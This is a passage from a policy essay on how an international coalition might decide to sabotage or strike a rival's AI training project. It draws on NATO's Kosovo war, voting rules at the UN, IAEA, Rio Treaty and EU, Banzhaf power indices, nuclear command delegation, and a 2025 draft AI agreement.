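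About 500 workers cleared away enough of the threads to restart the equipment within 15 hours. After a second attack on 8 May, they needed only four hours. NATO began sustained bombing of the grid on 23 May, less than two weeks before Milosevic accepted its terms.

France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro. GAO found that various allies worried about punishing civilians unduly, paying to rebuild what they destroyed and losing public support for the war. French leaders had reason to consider all three. The laws of war also prohibited at least part of Short's plan. They allow an attack on a power station that supplies air-defence radars, but not an attack meant to turn civilians against their government.

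Short was describing obstacles to his own plan, and Lambeth's account of Chirac's reasons relies on the American press, so neither is a neutral source on what France wanted. But even this American evidence shows that Chirac accepted a way to black out most of Serbia rather than simply refusing. The compromise made the attack less effective, as became clear the next day.

Washington also imposed major limits. Clinton publicly ruled out sending ground troops to fight, partly because he doubted that Congress and the allies would support it. Because Yugoslav troops did not have to fear an invasion, they had no need to gather where aircraft could find them. Clinton, his defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed the first night's targets with special care. The US government was also divided over the war, and on 28 April a resolution to authorise the air campaign failed in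 the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 213 to 213.

### Strikes outside NATO's channels

The United States ran part of the war separately. It kept its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and its cruise missiles under its own European Command, with their own schedule and targeting team. It withheld details of hundreds of these missions from its allies, and American aircraft sometimes appeared unexpectedly on the screens of NATO's radar planes.

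One reason was to protect secret technology, and another was fear of leaks. Clark later said that at least one ally, which he did not name, had passed targeting information to Yugoslavia. In April, cruise missiles struck two interior ministry buildings that had been full of employees the day before but were empty when hit. Each additional government that reviewed a target was another possible source of leaks.

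The allies kept some influence over the separate channel. Lambeth writes that American missions still went to outside review if the target was politically important or near civilians. The allies had less control over the other American missions, although they shared the consequences.

On 7 May a B-2 dropped three satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about a block away. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated the agency and knew its street address, but CIA staff matched the address to the wrong building. Their map, last updated in 1997, did not show the embassy, which had moved to the site in 1996. One CIA analyst had doubts, as did some working-level staff at European Command, but nobody resolved them before the attack.

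The bombs killed people in the embassy and put more than 20 others in hospital. They also caused a crisis between Washington and Beijing and disrupted negotiations to end the war. Political leaders stopped further bombing in Belgrade for two weeks. Many people, especially in China, believed that the attack was deliberate. Lambeth rejects this, arguing that the predictable damage to relations with China and to NATO's unity far outweighed any military benefit.

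Allied review might not have prevented the mistake, because reviewers in several capitals would have seen the same folder with the wrong building in it. Dietrich and List analysed this problem of shared evidence. An allied diplomat who had visited the embassy could have helped, because he would have had evidence of his own. After the bombing, NATO required people with first-hand knowledge of the targets to review them.

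For an ally worried about entrapment, the bombing of the Chinese embassy is more troubling than any vote. One member, the United States, used its own aircraft and intelligence and hit the embassy of a nuclear power during a war that all 19 allies were fighting.

### Did the vetoes make the war longer?

Some senior American officials told GAO that the campaign lasted two to three times longer than it would have without the political limits. By their estimate, it would otherwise have lasted 26 to 39 days. One official thought an early American plan could have succeeded in a few weeks. The officials reasoned that the slow start let Yugoslav forces adapt and led Milosevic to underestimate NATO's determination. Some also believed the slow start caused more damage in the end, since NATO bombed many targets of little value after failing to shock him.

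The estimate is an informed opinion about a campaign that never took place. It also covers much more than vetoes, including the unclear aims, the expectation of a short campaign and the absence of ground forces. And it assumes that heavy bombing in March would have made Milosevic surrender, as bombing is supposed to have done in June. Lambeth regards the bombing as the main cause of that surrender, but he also lists causes that took time to develop: Russia withdrew its support, a UN tribunal indicted Milosevic, and NATO began to think seriously about an invasion.

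Some senior US officials also told GAO that they doubted the war would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. The short list of targets made it possible for those governments to agree. Lambeth harshly criticizes the gradual escalation but accepts that it helped hold the alliance together. He reports that Ellis considered a campaign on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War politically unachievable.

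In a speech published by AFA, an American association of air power advocates, Short suggested that the United States should avoid this problem by deciding how it intends to fight and then asking its friends whether they want to join. This would have been difficult in 1999. The United States supplied about 70% of the aircraft, but they flew from bases in countries including Germany, Britain and Italy, whose ambassador had wanted the Easter pause. The American defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the Senate that the operation could not have taken place without allied bases and transit rights.

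According to the Congressional Record, Clark and Naumann agreed with a more modest test put to them at the Senate hearings, under which leaders should ask whether the greatest force that is politically achievable, even if less than decisive, is worth the risk of using. By that test the alliance was probably right to proceed, since it achieved its aims, lost nobody in combat and stayed united.

It is plausible that unanimity lengthened the war, but the factor of two or three is too uncertain to rely on heavily. It is also plausible, and just as hard to prove, that unanimity made the war possible. Both claims can be true, but neither addresses who suffered while NATO's members worked out what they could all accept. Most of the harm fell on the people of Kosovo, who had no seat on the Council.

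NATO was also lucky that its adversary's actions helped keep it united, which other coalitions can't count on. Lambeth argues that Milosevic could have strained the alliance badly if he had sat out the bombing. Instead, he expelled hundreds of thousands of people in front of television cameras, which gave doubtful governments a reason to continue.

### What carries over to an AI project

Several features of the 1999 procedure would suit a coalition against an AI project. Members could agree by consensus on the purpose and the permitted classes of target, let one official decide when to act, and require political leaders to approve any attack expected to cause many casualties. Governments with doubts could stay silent and keep their own forces at home.

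The coalition would have far fewer targets to review than NATO did. NATO's list of possible targets grew from 169 to more than 976 during the war, while the coalition in the March example faces one data centre, perhaps with a dozen important points such as substations, cooling plants and network connections. Its members could review all of them before the rival switched on the chips, so the two weeks that NATO often needed for a target would matter less. If the review started only after detection, those two weeks would take up over a third of the 36 days available.

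Greece's silence is a poor guide to how members would behave against a stronger opponent, because Yugoslavia had almost no means of striking back at NATO countries. A government that would have kept its doubts to itself in 1999 may well object to action against a rival with nuclear weapons and capable hackers. A mistake like the embassy bombing would also be more dangerous if it hit the state the coalition was already trying to deter.

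The largest difference is that NATO could try again. When it missed a target, hit only half a refinery or blacked out Serbia for 15 hours, its aircraft returned on another night, and Milosevic could do little to escape the growing pressure. A coalition may get only one good chance at a data centre. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a 15-hour power cut would delay them by about 15 hours. They would also know to move those copies to another site, where they could resume training out of the coalition's reach.

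Gradual escalation would therefore be a bad way to reconcile the members. Suppose one government accepts an attack on the substation but vetoes one on the backup generators, because they stand beside a workers' dormitory. In 1999 such a compromise would have delayed NATO somewhat, but against an AI project it could expose the coalition to all the risks of an attack and still leave the project running. Members that want a veto would do better to apply it to the whole plan, and to reject the plan if they can't accept an essential part.

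## Majority and weighted voting, and who must take part

In 1999 every NATO member kept its veto. A coalition that gives up the veto has to decide how many votes it needs to act, whether all votes count the same, and whether states that lose a vote must still take part. Majority voting produces fewer factual mistakes than a unanimity rule when members judge independently, but many governments will care more about what losing a vote commits them to.

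### How existing institutions count votes

The UN Security Council has 15 members with one vote each. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, substantive decisions need nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which are China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. In practice a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it. In January 2020 the Council passed a resolution with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

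The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself. The United States and China, where a dangerous AI project is most likely to arise, are both permanent members.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a much lower threshold. Its statute lets the 35-member Board of Governors find a state in breach of its obligations by a simple majority of members "present and voting", provided two-thirds of the Board attend. Abstentions don't count as votes. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, as Reuters reported. On 9 September 2026 it referred the breach to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution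 reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

The Board can do little more by itself. It can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for nuclear materials back, but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and Russia and China have vetoes there and are unlikely to allow them. A majority of the Board had established the breach without authorising any attack. Israel nonetheless began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in. The referral came almost 15 months after the finding.

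Majorities have more power under the Organization of American States' *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance* of 1947, usually called the Rio Treaty. Its members can agree by a two-thirds vote on measures ranging from recalling ambassadors to cutting off trade and using armed force. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, except that no state has to use armed force without its consent. This was a compromise. Argentina had wanted unanimity, while the United States and four others had at first proposed to bind only the states that voted in favour.

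The Rio Treaty also bars members from voting on disputes between members in which they are directly involved. An AI coalition would need a similar rule if it restrained its own members' projects, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would do.

The Rio Treaty requires votes from two-thirds of all the states that have ratified it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's referral of Iran would have failed by one vote under that rule, since two-thirds of 35 is 24. In the March example, three of the ten governments want immediate sabotage, two doubt the intelligence and five prefer sanctions. If those five abstained on a proposal for sabotage, it would pass by three votes to two under the IAEA's method but fail under the Rio Treaty's, which would require seven votes in favor.

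According to the Council of the European Union (EU)'s *Qualified majority*, a proposal needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes votes against it from at least four states, so three large states cannot block one alone.

For foreign and security policy, however, Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union normally requires unanimity. Ministers can use a qualified majority in a few cases, such as to implement an earlier decision or adopt a position that the heads of government asked for. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, thinks these exceptions leave broad scope for majority decisions on sanctions. But a government can stop such a vote by citing vital reasons of national policy, and the exceptions don't apply to decisions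 with military or defence implications.

The heads of government could extend majority voting to other non-military decisions, but only if they all agreed. They have never done so since the option became available in 2009, according to *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* (Kiorri, 2026). Duval reports that most governments have resisted even the existing exceptions, partly because they fear losing their own vetoes later.

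None of these four institutions lets a majority send an unwilling member's forces into combat. States have accepted majority rule for findings of fact and, less often, for sanctions.

### Why more votes may bring no more power

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 50, 30, 10 and 10 votes, and the coalition needs 60 to act. Seven groups have enough:

- A and B (80 votes), A and C (60), or A and D (60)
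- A, B and C (90), A, B and D (90), or A, C and D (70)
- all four (100)

A has a veto because it belongs to every winning coalition: the other three have only 50 votes together, which is too few to win. B has three times as many votes as C but no more power, since A needs only ten more votes and either can supply them.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures this. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. The index is the number of groups to which a member is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members:

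share of member i = s_i / (s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D).

A is critical to all seven groups. B is critical only to the group of A and B, because in any larger group C or D could replace it. Likewise, C and D are each critical only when paired with A alone. The counts add up to 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10, so A has 70% of the power and the others have 10% each.

The result depends heavily on how many votes the coalition requires.

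| Votes needed | A (50 votes) | B (30 votes) | C (10 votes) | D (10 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With a threshold of 70, each member's share of power happens to equal its share of the votes. At 80, C and D have no power, because A and B must both agree and need nobody else. B should therefore care more about raising the threshold from 60 to 70 than about getting a few extra votes.

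Members with equal votes can also have unequal power. On the Security Council, a group of yes votes wins if it contains all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such groups. All of them would lose without any one of the permanent members, but only 84 would lose without a given elected member. By the Banzhaf index, each permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the power and each elected member has 1.7%.

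The index treats every group as equally likely to form, although some governments nearly always vote together. It may also understate the value of a veto. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models a committee that bargains over how to share a benefit, and finds that members without a veto end up with nothing. With a threshold of 60, for example, A can make its three possible partners compete and choose the one that asks for the smallest share. A coalition against an AI project mainly shares out risks, so this finding matters more for side deals over chips, intelligence or protection than for the decision to strike.

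### What the weights could measure

If a coalition weighted votes by the number of AI chips each state has, it would give the most say to the states best able to build dangerous systems. Without China in the coalition, the United States would probably have more than half the votes, enough to pass anything under a simple majority. Weighting by chip production would favour Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and perhaps the Netherlands, which builds the machines for making them. That would suit an embargo, which depends on those suppliers.

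Weighting votes by gross domestic product would still favour the United States, but would give more weight to Japan and Germany. It would also roughly match what members can afford to pay. Weighting by population would favour India, which has more people than the United States, the EU and Japan together. Population is easiest to defend as a basis if the danger is an uncontrolled system that threatens everyone, but it would leave Taiwan and the Netherlands with very few votes.

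Weighting votes by exposure to retaliation would give more influence to the rival's neighbours and the states that host bases. This addresses the fear of entrapment most directly. But no statistical office measures exposure, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its own. The most exposed members may also be the easiest for the rival to intimidate.

A coalition could combine two measures, as the EU does. It might require the votes of seven of ten states that together supply two-thirds of the members' chips. The IAEA weights seats instead of votes. Each member of its Board has one vote, but the Board reserves places for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and for the leading member in any region not represented among those ten. The General Conference, in which all the agency's members vote, elects the rest with regard to regional balance.

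After the Kosovo war, some American officials suggested weighting NATO votes by population, though without enthusiasm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004). Critics replied that this was inappropriate when a country's survival and its soldiers' lives were at stake. The same objection applies to missile strikes on a nuclear power, but much less to export controls.

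### Permission, participation and payment

A coalition can vote on whether it may act, which members must take part, and who pays, and it can use a different rule for each. Under the Rio Treaty, two-thirds of the members can permit the use of force, but each state decides for itself whether to take part. The IAEA needs only a simple majority to find a breach but two-thirds to set its budget, and it divides most running costs among members using a scale based on UN contributions. A member that owes two years' contributions normally loses its vote. UNB reported that one Board member could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because of such arrears.

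Constructive abstention lets an EU government allow a decision without taking part in it. A government that abstains and makes a formal declaration doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the governments that do this make up at least a third of the member states and represent at least a third of the population. A single vote against still blocks the decision, so the procedure helps only when governments with doubts are willing to abstain.

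Kiorri counts two uses. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU launched a police and justice mission in Kosovo, and Ireland, Austria and Malta abstained in 2022 on lethal aid to Ukraine that they did not want to help fund. Five EU members did not recognise Kosovo's independence. EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service, found that the abstention helped start the Kosovo mission, but that the divisions it revealed put further strain on the mission's resources.

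Constructive abstention suits sabotage or a strike better than an embargo, which needs every important supplier to take part. According to *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in Context of International Economic Sanctions*, a state that abstains constructively need not implement the decision, so a state that supplies chips could abstain and claim a right to keep selling them. The duty not to obstruct arguably forbids such sales, but a coalition should say so explicitly and let only unimportant suppliers opt out.

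Exempting members from payment can also win their consent, but that consent may not last. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed on a €90 billion loan package for Ukraine, with an opt-out for Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Hungary later moved to veto the arrangement. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told Kiorri she thought this was the first time a member had vetoed something after agreeing not to. A coalition could guard against this by putting the exemption and the approval in one final decision.

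### How NATO left France out of a vote

In February 2003, as war against Iraq approached, the United States wanted NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. Belgium, France and Germany feared that early preparations would undermine efforts at the UN to avoid war. On 10 February Turkey formally asked for consultations, and the three governments objected under NATO's silence procedure to a proposal to begin the planning.

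On 16 February the Secretary General, George Robertson, concluded that the North Atlantic Council could make no further progress. NATO moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee with the agreement of every ally, including France, which had no seat there because it had left the alliance's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany was willing to grant Turkey's request, which left Belgium isolated.

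Belgium proposed amendments, and the committee discussed them at length. The final text linked the defence of Turkey to support for the UN process. That evening, Robertson (2003) announced that all 18 members had agreed to start planning for radar aircraft, missile defences and protection against chemical and biological weapons. Three days later the committee authorised the deployment, according to NATO.

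The allies kept the consensus rule and reduced the number of vetoes from 19 to 18 rather than outvoting anyone. Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* describes the move as a face-saving compromise. It worked because France was willing to let the others proceed and Belgium wasn't willing to block them alone. The authorisation came nine days after Turkey's request, a quarter of the 36 days available in the March example.

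NATO can't repeat this manoeuvre, because it dissolved the committee in 2010. The Congressional Research Service described a more general version, in which the Council would approve an operation and the states contributing forces would then form a committee to run it themselves. Some officials objected that small members might still insist on a full Council decision if the operation used NATO's radar aircraft or intelligence, since every member helps pay for them. An AI coalition that shares a cyber command or an intelligence centre would face the same objection.

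A smaller committee is easier to justify for defensive aid than for an attack. France lost little when other NATO members sent missile defences to Turkey. But if 18 of a coalition's 19 members bombed a rival's data centre, the rival might also retaliate against the nineteenth, even though it had no seat on the committee.

### When one member can act alone

A formal veto matters less if a powerful member can act anyway. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models bargaining between a superpower and other states with vetoes. He finds that because the superpower can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, it can win agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though these usually fall short of what it wanted most.

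In a simplified example, the possible responses to an AI project range from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (destroying the data centre). A strong member wants 10, and a doubtful member with a veto wants 2. Each dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from that member's preference. If the strong member cannot act alone, the doubtful member will veto anything above 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as doing nothing is.

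Now suppose the strong member can destroy the data centre alone, but doing so would be as bad for it as ending up 3 points from its goal. It prefers this to an agreement at 4, which would leave it 6 points away. The doubter would rather approve a response of 8 than have its partner act alone at 10, and the strong member also prefers 8 because it avoids the burden of acting alone. The doubter may therefore vote for a measure it would have vetoed if its partner had been weaker.

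The threat to act alone has to be credible. If the strong member would lose 7 points by acting alone, it would settle for 4. If the doubter mistakenly thinks the loss is 7 when it is really 3, it will refuse to go above 4, and its partner will act alone. Both then do worse than they would have at 8. Voeten likewise finds that uncertainty about the outside option can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

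Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) uses the argument to explain why the Security Council became much more active after the Cold War. The Council passed 22 resolutions under the part of the Charter that allows coercion from 1945 to 1989, and 145 from 1990 to 1998. American threats to intervene had become more credible because intervening no longer risked war with the Soviet Union. Bargaining led to authorised action in Bosnia and Haiti but failed over Kosovo and Iraq. The increase in resolutions fits the argument, although Russia and the West also disagreed less in the 1990s.

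Against a rival with nuclear weapons, an American threat to bomb alone would again be less credible, and partners could resist it more easily. A threat of covert sabotage is less risky to carry out and so harder to dismiss. Such threats also make votes less informative. If eight governments approve sabotage mainly because the ninth would otherwise do something worse, their approval is poor evidence that the project is dangerous.

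Powerful states still have reasons to seek a vote. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that when a state works through a body whose members have varied interests, foreign governments and their publics can learn something about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences. Working through a coalition of close allies would send a weaker signal, since outsiders would expect the allies to agree.

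### What the outvoted members still control

In 1964 the members of the Rio Treaty voted to break off diplomatic relations with Cuba. The decision was binding, but Mexico, which had voted against it, kept its relations. The sanctions survived because they did not depend on Mexico, but an embargo on AI chips might fail if a major supplier defected.

Military plans can depend on one country in the same way. On 1 March 2003, ten days after NATO authorised Turkey's defence, the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. More deputies voted for the proposal than against it, but abstentions left it short of the required majority of those present. The United States had to invade without a northern front from Turkey.

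A coalition should therefore work out who has power over each measure, as well as over each vote. Take the four states with 50, 30, 10 and 10 votes again, with 60 needed, and suppose that a strike requires an airfield that only C has. A and B can still pass the resolution with 80 votes, but they can't carry it out. The groups that can both approve and launch the strike are A and C, with or without B and D. A and C are critical to all four of these groups, and B and D to none. The Banzhaf index therefore gives A and C 50% each of the power over this strike, although C has only a tenth of the votes.

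Intelligence is harder to count, because a government that loses a vote can quietly share less of it. If C also ran the only informant inside the data centre, its partners might never learn what it was withholding.

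## Authority delegated to an official, a commander or a single member

Even a simple-majority vote takes time. A coalition that expects to be short of time can let someone decide on its behalf, as NATO did in January 1999 when it left the decision to start bombing to Solana. The members give up some control in exchange for speed, and how much depends on the terms of the delegation.

### The terms of a delegation

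Suppose the ten governments in the March example had agreed in January that the head of their joint cyber command could cut the power to any training run above an agreed size. A cautious government would have asked for limits. The commander might be allowed to cut the power only if two intelligence services with separate sources had reported the run, and for no more than 72 hours. Damaging the chips might be forbidden, and any three governments might be able to call off the operation.

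Who receives the authority matters as much as these limits. A coalition official has no country of his own to favour, but he has to borrow hackers and aircraft from the members. A military commander has forces but may also answer to his own government. NATO's supreme commander, for example, is always an American who also commands US forces in Europe. A single member state can act fastest and keep a secret best, but it will judge the evidence with its own interests in mind.

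Negotiators can easily neglect how a delegated power ends. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and its Resolution 678 had no end date. To withdraw the authority, the Council would have needed another resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. Both governments cited Resolution 678 in 2003 as part of their legal case for invading Iraq. If a coalition needs consensus to withdraw a power, any member that wants to keep it can block the withdrawal. The coalition can avoid this problem by having the power lapse on a fixed date unless the members renew it.

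### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the basic difficulty in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered and never to be used without an order. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many precautions against one failure make the other more likely. If only the president can release the weapons, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing him or cutting his communications. If many officers can release them, one may do so by mistake, in panic or in defiance of orders.

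A coalition faces the same trade-off. Suppose three officials have the power to stop a training run. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of being reachable and willing to act in time. In a year without an emergency, each has a 2% chance of mistakenly wanting to act. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Coalition acts in a real emergency | Coalition acts by mistake in a quiet year |
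|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.0008% |
| Any two must agree | 97% | 0.1% |
| Any one can act | 99.9% | 6% |

Requiring two of the three officials to agree only slightly weakens the assurance that the coalition will always act when it should and never act when it shouldn't. American missile crews follow a similar principle, since two officers must turn the launch keys. The rule gives much less protection against mistakes if both officials rely on the same false report.

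### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower put more weight on ensuring that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed than on preventing unauthorised use. Soviet bombers might reach American cities before anyone could contact him, so in 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence without a further presidential decision. He approved a broader authorisation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 a small number of senior commanders had detailed instructions.

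Starting in 1998, the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published documents about these arrangements. The commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad, but only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. Eisenhower worried that somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish, and he was reluctant to put the arrangement in writing.

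His successors added safeguards. In 1962 John Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a crew without the code could not arm them. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Pentagon told the Americans guarding nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy that nobody was to fire them without the president's specific authorisation, even after a Soviet attack. Kennedy wanted to keep a local clash from starting a nuclear war while he was still negotiating.

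Some of the standing instructions were badly out of date by the time Lyndon Johnson approved a change in October 1968. They had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012, this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental. An AI coalition would have to revise its instructions much more often, because a training run that looks alarming one year may be routine two years later.

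The nuclear case only partly supports delegation for an AI coalition. Eisenhower's commanders were to act when they could not reach the president. In the March example, all ten governments can be reached and have 36 days, but they disagree, so a commander who acts without them is overriding them. He is also acting on weaker evidence, because a nuclear explosion leaves little doubt that an attack has begun, while a training run may turn out to be harmless.

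A mistaken power cut would do far less damage than a mistaken nuclear strike, so members could reasonably accept a higher risk of error when they delegate authority to order a brief one. This argument is much weaker for missile strikes on a nuclear-armed state's territory.

### Authority to prepare

NATO has delegated authority in smaller steps. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the allies created a "spearhead" force that could reinforce a threatened member within days. In June 2015, NATO announced that defence ministers had enlarged the wider NATO Response Force from 13,000 to as many as 40,000 personnel and given the supreme commander new powers.

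General Philip Breedlove, NATO's commander at the time, had previously needed to go through a cumbersome approval process just to stage troops, according to the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes. NATO then gave him the authority to "alert, stage and prepare" them himself, as Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg (2015) put it in *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*. Breedlove still had to wait for a political decision before deploying them.

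The spearhead force normally needed about five days to respond, or 48 hours on heightened alert, and the new powers might save a couple of days in a sudden crisis, according to a report republished by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The report quotes the analyst Jonathan Eyal, who warned that the powers would be meaningless unless governments also made decisions faster.

An AI coalition would gain more from the same idea. In the March example, the cyber command could start its 20 days of preparation as soon as somebody detects the run, while the members are still judging the evidence. The governments would then have 56 days to decide instead of 36, and none would have to give up its vote on the attack itself.

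Preparation also carries risks, however. NATO can assemble troops on its members' territory, but hackers preparing to sabotage a data centre may first have to break into the data centre's networks. If the rival discovers them, it may treat the intrusion as an attack or close the route they meant to use. Members might therefore let the command study the site and build its tools, but decide for themselves whether to enter the rival's systems.

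### Authority to fire

Air defence often leaves too little time for a meeting. A ballistic missile fired at Europe from the Middle East could arrive within about 15 minutes, so NATO's 32 governments would have to agree beforehand on the rules for intercepting it. Aircraft and drones are slower, and for two decades the allies that patrolled Baltic airspace kept the decision to shoot with their national governments.

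That changed after a series of incursions in September 2025. Nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO responded with a broader air defence operation called Eastern Sentry. Later that month, three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes over Estonia. Members had different rules on when to fire. Euronews (2025) reported that one might accept a radar reading while another required the pilot to see the target first, although NATO officials denied that such differences had caused problems over Poland. The chair of NATO's military committee said that either the pilot or the supreme commander could make the decision, depending on the threat, according to Defense One (2025). Poland said it would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission.

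In spring 2026 the Baltic mission opened fire for the first time in its 22 years. A Romanian jet shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May, and a French jet did the same over Latvia on 8 June. At a July summit in Ankara, the allies agreed to turn the mission from air policing into air defence. The new mandate includes authority to destroy objects that threaten Baltic airspace, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026).

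*NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from the defence newsletter Großwald, reports that the authority to fire now lies with the supreme commander, who delegates it to the pilot through an operations centre in Germany. Responsibility for a misidentified aircraft moves with that authority from a national capital to the alliance's command, the newsletter notes. The leaders gave no date for the change to take effect when they announced it.

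Members can still attach caveats, which are national limits on how their own forces may be used. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders had to work around dozens of them, according to DroneXL (2026). A caveat lets the mission continue while a government keeps its own jets out of actions it cannot justify at home. An AI coalition could let members set similar limits on the use of their hackers, airfields and intelligence.

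The Baltic states want the drones over their own territory shot down, and a mistake would usually involve a single aircraft, though it could still be terrible if the aircraft carried passengers. A data centre inside a rival's borders is a very different target. If the coalition delegates anything like a pilot's authority, it should probably be the power to defend members' own networks or to seize smuggled chips in their own ports.

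### The Council and the Director-General in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues combine several kinds of delegation in their draft agreement. The United States and China make up the initial Executive Council, which takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. Any state that joins the Council later will also have a veto. The Council may invite members of the agreement without a seat to take part in its debates.

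The Coalition Technical Body, which sits below the Council, tracks chips, monitors permitted training and maintains the detailed rules. Any Council member can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to be able to decide quickly and the two governments whose participation matters most to keep control.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the computation limits on training, the size at which a chip cluster requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The power to act quickly is useful because a new algorithm could suddenly make a previously safe amount of computation dangerous.

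Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so either government could apparently cancel a change before its thirty days are up, even on the first day. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) likewise describes the changes as lasting thirty days unless the Council objects. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a change that has lapsed. If he may, he could keep a temporary change in force for as long as neither government objects.

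The Director-General is fairly well protected from dismissal. The Council appoints him for four years and can recall him, but a recall presumably counts as a proactive decision and so needs consensus. A Director-General who angers Washington could therefore keep his job if Beijing supports him. This protects his independence, but it could also protect a Director-General who favours the government that defends him.

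American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval before a training run above the monitoring threshold begins. Once the run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. But any Council member can veto that order, including the government whose company is training the model.

### Harder to inspect than to attack

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, to provide clarification. An accuser that isn't satisfied with the answer can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

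The Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The suspected state must then give access within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. In the best case, inspectors could enter the site six days after the first complaint. But if the site is in the United States or China, the suspected government can veto the inspection.

The Council must find a violation before it can demand extra monitoring, make a state give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. That finding also needs consensus, so either of the two governments can block a finding against itself and the measures that would follow. The Rio Treaty avoids this problem by barring states from voting in their own disputes.

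Article XII, by contrast, lets any single member take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks. There must be "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must come after measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews it only afterwards.

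| Step | Who decides | Can the United States or China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold at once | Director-General | Apparently, by vetoing the change |
| Keep the change after 30 days | Executive Council | Yes |
| Pause a monitored training run | Technical body | Yes |
| Inspect a suspected site | Executive Council | Yes |
| Find a state in violation | Executive Council | Yes |
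| Sabotage, seize or bomb | Any single member | No |
| Condemn such an action afterwards | Executive Council | Yes |

The agreement's members therefore need the consent of both leading powers to inspect a building, but any one member can bomb it on its own judgement. The state that acts also decides whether the evidence is credible and whether there is time to try sanctions first. Afterwards it must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and give the conditions under which it will stop.

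The later review is unlikely to restrain the Council's own members. If the United States attacks a data centre, it can block a finding that the attack was disproportionate. A smaller state facing such a finding would need only one Council member to block it. Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the requirements, but if the United States and China disagree about whether an action met them, nobody can settle the question.

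The Director-General's emergency power can help give a member grounds for an attack under Article XII. Suppose a state outside the agreement is training a model small enough to need no approval. If the Director-General lowers the ban to below the size of that run, the run immediately breaks the limits. The draft presumes that development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits without the technical body's authorisation. A member could then cite the run as grounds for an attack, although no government had voted on either the new limit or the attack. The member would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

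### The case for Article XII

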